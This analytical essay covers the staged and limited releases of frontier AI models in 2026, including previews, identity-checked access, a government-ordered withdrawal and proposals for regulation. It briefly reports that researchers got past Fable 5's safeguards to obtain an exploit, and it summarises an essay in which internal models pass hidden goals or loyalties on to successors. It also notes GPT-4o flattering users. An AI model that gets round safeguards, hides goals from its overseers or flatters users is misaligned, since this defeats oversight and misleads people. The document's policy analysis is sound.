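A lab that is short of computing power loses less from a preview than the formula suggests. If it could serve only a quarter of demand anyway, it loses nothing by limiting the preview to that quarter, and it can choose the customers. Anthropic may have been close to this position in 2026. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*, a digest of other outlets' reporting, says that demand strained the company's supply of computing power as its annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion. This is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that a shortage ever determined a release date.

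A preview can also slow down copying. Rivals can train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation, and they need a great many answers to do it. If only vetted customers have access, rivals will find those answers harder to collect. Suppose each week of preview postpones the end of the lead by *k* weeks. The share of lead revenue lost then falls to

(1 − *s* − *k*)·*W*/*L*

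With a seven-week lead, the four-week preview costs the lab 43 percent of its lead revenue if *k* is zero, 14 percent if *k* is one half, and nothing if *k* is three quarters. But *k* is probably close to zero against a rival that is building its own model from scratch, because a preview doesn't slow that work.

Liability is a fairly weak incentive for staged release. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* reports that software companies disclaim responsibility for harm in the contracts their users accept, and that lawyers have struggled to establish what counts as careless software development. Suppose a preview would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but the lab would have to pay for only 2 percent of it. The preview would save the lab $10 million, far less than the $370 million it gives up in the example above.

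Reputation probably matters more, especially to Anthropic, which has made safety central to its brand. If something goes wrong in a preview, fewer people suffer and the lab can fix the problem before most customers see it. A preview also suggests that a model is unusually powerful, which is good advertising, so outsiders can't infer from a preview alone that a lab is being careful.

Hosted access makes a staged release easy to reverse. A lab can widen, extend or end a preview at any time. It can also cut off access to a model altogether, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after an American export-control order (*Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, 2026). Easy withdrawal makes a preview easier to run but also less necessary, because a lab that can switch off a rude or inaccurate model within the hour has less reason to try it on a few people first. A preview is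 more useful for guarding against harm that would remain after the lab withdrew the model.

### How long should defenders have a head start?

Software flaws are the best-studied example of such harm. A *dual-use model* can help a defender, such as a company, find and repair a flaw in its program, but it can also help an attacker exploit that flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long a lab should let defenders use such a model before attackers can.

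In this analysis, each flaw starts a race between a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each attempt at a step takes a week, and its probability of success depends on which AI model that side has. The average number of weeks a step takes is therefore one divided by that probability.

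Landolt and colleagues estimated these probabilities for Claude Opus 4.6 and the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. The chance of writing a working exploit in a given week rose most, from 14 to 26 percent. For a single flaw, leaving out the attacker's option of working backwards from a patch, their estimates give these average times:

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
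|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the better model, both work faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks because the attacker has fewer steps and the model improves those steps most. If only the defender gets the model, the patch comes out first.

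The lab in this model chooses the window that maximizes defenders' welfare minus a fixed cost for each week of delay. For Mythos Preview, with two flaws to fix at once, the best window was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate release to everyone. Landolt and colleagues then varied the probabilities to reflect their uncertainty, with only one flaw to fix. Some window beat both immediate release and full withholding in 95 percent of the trials for Mythos Preview, and in at least 80 percent for three earlier steps from one model to the next.

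The case for having a window is stronger than the case for making it 24 weeks. The best window was 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two. The probabilities came from five experts simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, who converted benchmark scores into weekly success rates. No public data exist on the cost of delay, so Landolt and colleagues picked a value from the range that puts the best window between zero and the maximum.

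The lab in Landolt and colleagues' model has no rivals and counts every benefit to defenders as its own. A real lab with a 26-week lead over its rivals would lose 69 percent of the revenue from that lead if it spent 24 of those weeks in a preview that served a quarter of demand. Landolt and colleagues recognise that a lab weighing its private costs may choose a shorter preview than society would want.

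Giving defenders early access is useful only if they work hard before attackers get access too. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs what it finds, while the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. Early access lets the bank start searching before the attacker can. How well it uses that time depends on how much of the damage from a breach it would have to pay for.

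Gans finds that making the bank liable for only part of the harm can be better than making it liable for all of it, because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly will hurry. The bank may then spend more on extra defence than that defence prevents in expected harm. If the early-access window is long enough, full liability becomes best, since the bank can make its repairs before the attacker gets access. But a long window also delays access for everyone else, and when wide access is valuable enough, a shorter window with weaker liability can be the better combination.

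In Gans's model, the best choice may be to withhold the AI model, stage its release or release it all at once, depending on the costs. When both sides have better search tools, staging is the best choice in more cases, but the best window isn't necessarily longer. These results apply when the bank starts with few flaws. They concern the liability of the company that uses the AI model, so we can't infer from them how much liability a lab should bear.

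### Attackers who find another way in

A head start for defenders is worth little if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Commey models this for a lab deciding whether to publish a model's weights. The lab can keep the model hosted, give it to selected defenders before publishing, or publish at once, with or without safeguards. While the lab holds the weights back, attackers and defenders look for substitutes, such as a foreign model or, for attackers, stolen weights.

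In Commey's baseline, a sophisticated attacker such as a state agency takes an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute for a withheld model, and a typical defender takes 1.43 years. The chance of having found one after *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average wait, so after one year the attacker has a 61 percent chance and the defender 50 percent. Withholding the model therefore delays the defenders it was meant to protect longer than it delays their most dangerous opponents.

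There are still reasons to withhold a model's weights. Petty criminals have few other ways to get such a model, so withholding it delays them most, and a lab can't recall weights once it has published them. If a lab does publish, safeguards may help, because many casual users won't manage to remove them, though an expert can.

If selected defenders get the model first, they have to finish deploying their protection before the window closes and before attackers find a substitute. If deployment takes 1/*μ* years on average, attackers need 1/*λ* years and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is

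*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) · (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

In the baseline, deployment takes about five months on average. A six-month window has a 60 percent chance of success, and a four-week window only 17 percent, so the preview that earlier seemed expensive to the lab may be too short to protect many people. If defenders need two years and attackers need three months, a one-year window succeeds 11 percent of the time, and making it longer hardly helps.

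Commey ran 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each of the four policies was best in some of them. Publishing at once with safeguards was best in 44 percent, a window for defenders in 31 percent, permanent hosting in 18 percent and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These figures depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent hosting was best almost a third of the time. The model is most useful for identifying what a lab should measure before it claims that withholding gives defenders time, starting with how fast they deploy protection.

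Commey also warns against trusting a lab's own preference about how widely to release a model. Hosting a model brings in subscriptions, usage data and dependent customers whether or not it makes anyone safer, so a lab may restrict access more than is good for society. A company that wants its open model to become the industry standard may instead restrict access too little, because it gains from publishing the model while misuse harms other people.

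### Can delay make AI more dangerous?

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, describes a risk inside the lab while the public waits. Staff can use a new model as soon as they have trained it, including to build the next one. If the model has goals that its makers didn't intend, or secretly serves a small group, it could pass those goals or loyalties on to a more powerful successor. By the time the lab tests the successor for public release, it may be too late to intervene.

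The essay argues that delaying only the public release makes this danger worse, because it widens the gap between what the lab has and what others can see. Governments and outside researchers then know less about what AI can do, and a small group has the strongest systems to itself. The essay also argues that a preview for selected partners provides few of the benefits of public release. It therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the lab also slows development and its own internal use.

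The strongest reply concerns misuse, and the essay partly accepts it. It grants that waiting probably reduces the near-term risk from criminals and terrorists, and that biological weapons may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks. It also accepts that releasing a model lets rivals copy it and use it for their own AI research, which could speed up the race. The essay calls this plausibly the biggest downside of public release, but tentatively concludes that the benefits are greater.

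*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some evidence on whether a head start helps defenders. It compares the large American organisations that Anthropic allowed to use Mythos Preview for defensive work from spring 2026 with technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Organisations with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese and Russian firms, and still fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

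Disclosing a flaw can also help attackers, but Mosk found no sign that they exploited the additional flaws disclosed. Before the programme, attackers exploited 1.4 percent of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell largely because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody was exploiting. This is good evidence that the head start did not increase attacks, but weaker evidence that it prevented them.

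Outside researchers, who are paid to report flaws to software companies, did not have the model. Those who had worked only on code from the firms chosen to receive it reported 57 percent fewer flaws in those firms' code and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Companies without the model may therefore have benefited a little from extra human attention.

Mosk's study doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, because attackers would have had it too. It also doesn't test the essay's main concern, which is about the next model rather than this one. A lab could reconcile the two positions by giving defenders a short head start, telling outside evaluators and governments what the model can do, and not using the model for its own AI research until general availability. The last step would be the hardest for a lab to accept,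 because it would slow work on its next model.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic publicly committed not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to pause. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

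Anthropic's main reason was competition. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME, as quoted in Futurism, that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models." The company also said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had been slow to act, and no company could meet the strictest security standards alone.

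The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were also critical at first, fearing that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

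Williams and Freund became more positive about the new policy after reading it more closely. The old promise already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. They had doubted that the company would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also welcomed the regular risk reports that the new policy requires. But they argued, reasonably, that if competition keeps any lab from stopping alone, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind every lab. They thought it was doing less than its own argument called for.

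A company has an interest in blaming its rivals for an unpopular decision, so Anthropic's explanation is only moderate evidence of competitive pressure. The head of Google DeepMind has expressed a similar concern about slowing down alone, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, but he has the same interest. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise because of what it might later lose by pausing.

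The new policy still requires Anthropic to hold back a highly capable model if the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. This fits the lead-time formula, because a lab with a long lead loses little by waiting. But clear evidence of such a lead will be hard to find when labs release new models every few weeks.

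Six weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic announced the limited preview of Mythos. Competition evidently did not stop it from holding back its most capable model for a while. A pause costs much more than a preview because it has no fixed end and brings in no revenue from the new model. Pressure from rivals may therefore rule out an open-ended pause but still allow a preview of several weeks.

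### Do vendors' reasons apply to labs?

A short lead over competitors is the strongest commercial reason for a lab to skip a staged release, and it has little to do with why software vendors refuse pilots. The table rates how each of the vendors' reasons applies to a lab. "Strong" would mean that a reason discourages a lab from staging a release about as much as it discourages a vendor from granting a pilot, and "reversed" means that it encourages the lab to stage the release.

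| Vendor's reason for refusing a pilot | Effect on a lab's staged release | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Information: a trial may reveal that the product disappoints | Reversed | A preview shows the lab its model's faults before the public and most rivals see them |
| Integration: setting up a small trial costs almost as much as a full system | Weak | The lab already runs the model on its own computers, so admitting a few customers first takes little extra work |
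| Contracts: a trial delays a large signed commitment | Weak | Much of a lab's revenue depends on usage, so a preview postpones some fees but seldom puts a large contract at risk |
| Control of results: a customer may publish a bad result | Reversed | The lab chooses who tests a preview and can require them to keep the results confidential |

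## Limited releases by frontier labs, chosen and requested

Since April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each given at least one new model to a small group of customers before releasing it to the public, despite strong competition and short leads over rivals. Anthropic and Google announced their limited releases as their own decisions. OpenAI limited one of its releases because the US government asked it to. Two weeks earlier, a government order had led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers.

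### From smaller models to smaller groups

OpenAI made the term "staged release" familiar in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user typed. The company worried that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so when it announced the model in February, it published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

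The delay gave researchers time to compare the versions. In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August, so releasing the full model probably added little risk. The delay had also become much less useful in August, when two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

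Anyone could download GPT-2, so OpenAI could not reverse any of these steps. In 2020 it offered the next model, GPT-3, only as a hosted service, and it admitted people from a waiting list until November 2021. At each new stage, OpenAI now gave more users access to the same model instead of releasing a larger model to everyone, and it could remove a user who misused it. By 2026 labs were also varying the safeguards for different users. A bank's security team may use a model that helps it attack its own software, while the public uses the same model with that help blocked.

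### Mythos Preview and its public version

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not put it on general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model and announced no plans to release it commercially. The company had never before published such a document for a model it wasn't selling.

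The stated reason was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and says more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google Cloud vice president, announced that the company was offering the model to a few of its customers from 7 April. On 2 June Anthropic expanded the programme to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, and 9to5Mac (2026) relays a report that Samsung and NATO were among them.

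Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. That would be about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations, so Anthropic probably did not expect much revenue from the preview. It may not have lost much either, since demand for its existing models was already straining its computing power. The preview was also good publicity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all launch partners, sell Anthropic's models through their own clouds, so Anthropic had commercial reasons to treat them well.

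Before wider release, Anthropic learned that Mythos Preview was useful to defenders. It reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and Mosk's figures on disclosed flaws also suggest that it was useful. By late May, Anthropic had concluded that models this capable needed stronger safeguards before general release. Its partners' experience could show how dangerous the model might be, but hardly anything about whether those safeguards would work, because the partners were doing the kind of work that a public version would have to block.

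Anthropic never opened Mythos Preview to everyone. On 9 June, nine weeks after the preview began, it released a newer model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that this model has two versions, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each conversation and block help with cyberattacks. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that they would miss fewer harmful ones.

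Using classifiers to block some requests costs a lab much less in lost sales than holding back the whole model. An architecture firm can use Fable 5 for everything it does, and Anthropic gives up sales mainly to people who work on security or whose ordinary requests the classifiers block by mistake.

### Access that depends on who the customer is

Labs have also set up access programmes that, unlike previews, have no planned end. Customers must prove their identity before using a model's most dangerous abilities. OpenAI released its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to vetted security teams under its Trusted Access programme, according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

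Anthropic now has separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. By November the newest model in them was Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it as the same model as the public Fable 5.2. It costs $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model returns. Prices have fallen by two-thirds in seven months, from $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview, but access has stayed restricted. Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse.

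Google runs a limited release called the Fairwind Program for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* reports more than 650 partners. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's background, only internal security teams may use the models, and partners may not share or resell access. Partners must also track which employees use the models and how.

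In July Google released a specialised model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, in what it called a limited-access pilot for governments and trusted partners. Google DeepMind (2026) gave the same reason as Anthropic, that defenders should find and fix flaws before attackers exploited them. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published no selection criteria, price or date for general release. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the pilot was the first step of a staged release or a permanent restriction.

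Identity checks have a commercial use too. Organisations apply to Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team. Google sends applicants who aren't yet Cloud customers to a page on how to get started, so a security team that wants the model may bring Google a new Cloud customer.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the Commerce Department issued an order under its export-control powers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the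 first known use of export controls for this kind of purpose.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then tested older and weaker models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these tests were sound, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the safeguards and agreed that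 they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no lab can yet make a model that is impossible to trick, so applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but only under a law with a fair and transparent process.

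The restrictions ended in steps. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter mentioned no change for Fable 5, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's 30 June letter telling Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, almost 19 days after going offline.

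Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly and to provide computing power for government research.

A few hundred well-behaved customers in a limited preview of Fable 5 would probably not have found the bypass, which came as a surprise even after government testers, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. But a preview would have made the withdrawal less disruptive, because far fewer people would have come to depend on the model. If Anthropic had already checked its customers' identities, it might also have been able to cut off only the people the order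 covered.

### OpenAI's preview at the government's request

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the offices were those responsible for cybersecurity and science policy, and that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A person familiar with the request told Axios the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

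OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview, and that OpenAI had told the government this was "not our preferred long term model". The company repeated the objection publicly when the preview began on 26 June. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders who need them. OpenAI accepted the process because it thought this was the fastest way to a broad release.

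About 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, another DeepLearning.AI article. OpenAI gave their names to the government but not to the public. The preview covered three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI said Terra was comparable to GPT-5.5 at half the price, and anyone could already buy GPT-5.5. Holding Terra back for two weeks may therefore have provided very little protection, although OpenAI reported that all three models had improved on a test of exploiting software flaws.

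OpenAI wanted to find out whether its safeguards would interfere with legitimate work. Twenty organisations can reveal a filter that wrongly blocks one request in 1,000, because together they will send many thousands of requests. They are less likely to reveal a problem that affects only certain kinds of business. If a filter breaks the normal work of one organisation in 50, a group of 20 has only a 33 percent chance of including at least one affected organisation.

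OpenAI needed few, if any, customers to search for ways around the safeguards. Before the preview, it had spent more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on an older type of Nvidia chip, on automated attacks against its own model. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million, far less than the revenue a lab can lose by delaying a major model for two weeks.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its participation voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's situation. But OpenAI agreed to the preview just after the government had shown what it could do to a model it was worried about. However, Axios's source said OpenAI had been discussing the release with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline, so it may have agreed to some early testing anyway.

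Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration cleared the models for a broad launch on Tuesday 7 July. OpenAI released them that Thursday, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The preview had lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI also benefited from the delay, because the company is harder to blame if people misuse a model that the government helped to release.

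### Google's two-week previews

In autumn 2026, Google limited the release of two consecutive general-purpose models. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported on 1 October that Google was releasing Gemini 4 Argon first to selected members of the Fairwind Program. Google opened it to a wider public on 13 October.

Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed on 28 October. Only some cyber defenders could use it at first, and Google planned to extend access gradually to other Fairwind partners (KIberblick, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). Google promised a broad release "as soon as possible" after it had gathered feedback and improved its guardrails (Franzen, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, 2026). It opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers 13 days later, on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu,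 *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026).

Google had already run many of its safety tests when the preview began. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon. In one test, no attack hijacked it with instructions hidden in text. These results came from benchmarks and internal use, so they don't show what the defenders' feedback added. Two weeks is long enough to adjust a filter that blocks too much, but very short for defenders who have to find flaws, fix them and distribute the repairs. In the baseline of Commey's model, defenders with a 13-day window have only about an 8 percent chance of finishing in time.

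Most of Carbon's time in the lead seems to have passed during the preview. When Google announced Carbon, Artificial Analysis gave it 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5 and two more than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, a day before most customers could use Carbon. Anthropic reports higher scores for Fable 5.2 than for Carbon on all but one of the tests for which it lists both.

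Even so, Google may not have lost much money. It charged the same introductory price for Carbon as for Argon, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so a customer who stayed with Argon for two more weeks paid Google just as much for the same amount of text. Google would have lost sales mainly to customers who were choosing a supplier in those two weeks or who would have used Carbon more heavily than Argon. It also got to announce the top-ranked model while still working on the guardrails.

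It is hard to tell how freely Google chose these previews. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, says Carbon was taking part in the government's voluntary testing of new models. By then every lab had seen what happened to Fable 5. But Google had already used a limited pilot for a specialised model in July, and it cited feedback and guardrails as its reasons for limiting Carbon.

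### Does selected access favour large customers?

The organisations that got early access were mostly large or well connected. OpenAI itself complained that the process for its preview shut out developers and defenders who needed the model. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* raises a similar concern about selective access in general.

A good argument for starting with large software makers is that if a flaw affects a program on 100 million computers, the program's maker can protect all of them with a single update. Small companies that use the program could find the same flaw but would still have to wait for the maker to fix it. Project Glasswing included the Linux Foundation for this reason, and Anthropic gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

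The argument doesn't cover software that small organisations write for themselves. A regional hospital, for example, may have its own booking system, which no partner in the programme will check for flaws. When attackers get a similar model, the hospital will be as exposed as before. Mosk's finding that outside researchers turned their attention to companies without access suggests that a few such organisations got some help, but not that it was enough to make up for their lack of access.

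Giving only selected companies access can also affect competition. CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security products, were Glasswing launch partners. They could use Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own products months before smaller rivals could. Google limits this advantage by allowing only internal security teams to use its models, so a bank can't use its early access to write better trading software. This rule does less to protect a security company's competitors than a bank's.

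Meeting a lab's entry conditions involves fixed costs, like the integration work in an enterprise pilot. Suppose it costs $50,000 to set up the logins, usage records and legal review that a lab requires. A bank will barely notice the expense, but for a security firm with ten employees it is $5,000 a person. Labs could reduce the imbalance by paying these costs for small applicants or by letting trusted security firms run checks on their behalf. The second option would require Google to change its rule against sharing access.

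Nationality matters as well as size. When the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 in June, only American organisations got it back at first, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners at the end of the month. A hospital in Canada may run the same vulnerable software as one in Ohio, so the delay did not reflect a difference in risk.

### Two proposals for permanent rules

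OpenAI and Anthropic both want Congress to replace these case-by-case negotiations with a law, and in June 2026 they published rival proposals. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology analysis of OpenAI's plan, explains the main difference. OpenAI would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release, but CAISI could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the lab could release the model without the evaluation.

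OpenAI's requirement would therefore be limited by CAISI's capacity to evaluate models. Suppose five labs each release a new model every two months, and one CAISI team needs 30 days to evaluate a model. The 30 evaluations a year would take 900 team-days, so CAISI would need at least two and a half teams to keep up. With only one team, most models would reach the public before CAISI had finished testing them.

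A finished evaluation might not change much either. If CAISI found a serious problem, a careful lab could delay its model, but it would risk losing customers to a rival that ignored a similar finding. OpenAI's plan relies on legal liability to discourage labs from ignoring such findings. Khan points out that the plan states liability only as a general principle and leaves lawmakers to turn it into a workable standard.

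Anthropic's plan, published eight days after OpenAI's, resembles American aircraft certification. The government could block a model that failed its tests or reverse a release. Waiting would no longer put a company at a competitive disadvantage, because a rival with an equally dangerous model would have to wait too. But the plan would give officials great power over products that hundreds of millions of people use, and the Fable 5 order shows how much harm they could do by acting on weak evidence.

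Both plans need an agreed way to measure the dangers, which doesn't exist yet. Khan considers this gap especially serious for the risk that a lab loses control of its AI. The Fable 5 dispute raised a smaller version of the same problem, because Anthropic and the government had no common scale for judging how bad a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others can find it.

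On that scale, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point if weaker models could do the same things. With such a standard, the government might have asked for a fix within days instead of stopping the model for everyone. A lab that helps write the standard has an interest in making bypasses look minor, so someone outside the industry should have the final say.

The rules could also affect which companies become frontier labs. Khan calls the tests and audits in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to reach the frontier. Anthropic's plan would probably have a similar effect, since an established lab can spread the cost of testing over far more customers.

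Both companies have since changed their positions. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, under which the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. This power is much weaker than the one Anthropic proposed in June. In November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and go past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. This would go further than OpenAI's June plan in one respect, because poor safeguards could stop a lab from moving ahead.

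### How much labs disclose about release stages

Outsiders can judge a limited release only if they know who took part and what the lab learned. Anthropic named its main Glasswing partners and gave the approximate number of the rest. OpenAI did not name its 20 preview customers or say what kinds of organisation they were. The Fairwind Program states who may apply and what conditions they must meet, but Google gave no criteria for choosing the partners in its July pilot.

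Labs disclose even less about results. Anthropic promised to share what it learned from Project Glasswing, and OpenAI explained beforehand what its preview would test. Neither seems to have published how many faults its preview exposed that earlier testing had missed. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether a preview exposed real problems or only delayed the launch.

The industry as a whole has become less open. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 AI developers on how much they disclosed about their models, from training data to release and use. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The index covers the period before the releases described here, so it can't show whether government involvement has since made labs more open.

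### Refusal, low cost or pressure?

The table sets the main releases side by side. A vetted group means one whose members the lab or the government had approved.

| Model | Who got it first | Time until general availability | Who wanted the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Never; a related model with stronger safeguards followed after nine weeks | Anthropic |
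| Fable 5 (June) | Everyone | None, but offline for almost 19 days soon after launch | Nobody at launch; the government later restricted it |
| GPT-5.6 (June) | About 20 vetted organisations | 13 days | The government |
| Gemini 4 Argon (autumn) | A vetted group of defenders | About two weeks | Google |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (October) | A vetted group of defenders | 13 days | Google, during voluntary government testing |

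These labs do stage releases, but they seem to do so mostly when it costs them little money. The three shortest previews in the table lasted about two weeks each, and existing customers could keep paying for older models in the meantime. Anthropic waited longer with Mythos, but it was probably short of computing power and soon found a way to sell most of the model's abilities to everyone. No lab in the table kept a finished model's ordinary abilities off the market for the 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues found best for defenders.

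Government pressure explains the GPT-5.6 preview and probably influenced later releases, but it is a poor explanation for Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it began working with the government on the new testing policy about ten weeks before the end of June, roughly two weeks after the preview began. The company had cooperated with government testers before that, so officials may have privately encouraged the preview, but no public evidence shows that they asked for it.

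Google's previews are the most informative about what labs will do from now on, because they are what we would expect both from government pressure and from labs losing little by delaying a full release. If pressure matters more, labs would probably go back to immediate releases when the government loses interest. If the small loss matters more, previews would probably continue but get shorter whenever a rival is about to release something better. A lab could show that it also cares about safety for its own sake by extending a preview after testers find a serious problem, even though a competitor has already caught up.

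All the limited previews in the table involved models with strong cyber abilities, and most of the first users were security professionals. They are good people to ask about software flaws, but are much less likely to notice that a model flatters lonely users, as GPT-4o did, or gives students answers that leave them knowing less. To catch such faults, a lab would have to start with quite different users and follow them for longer than two weeks.
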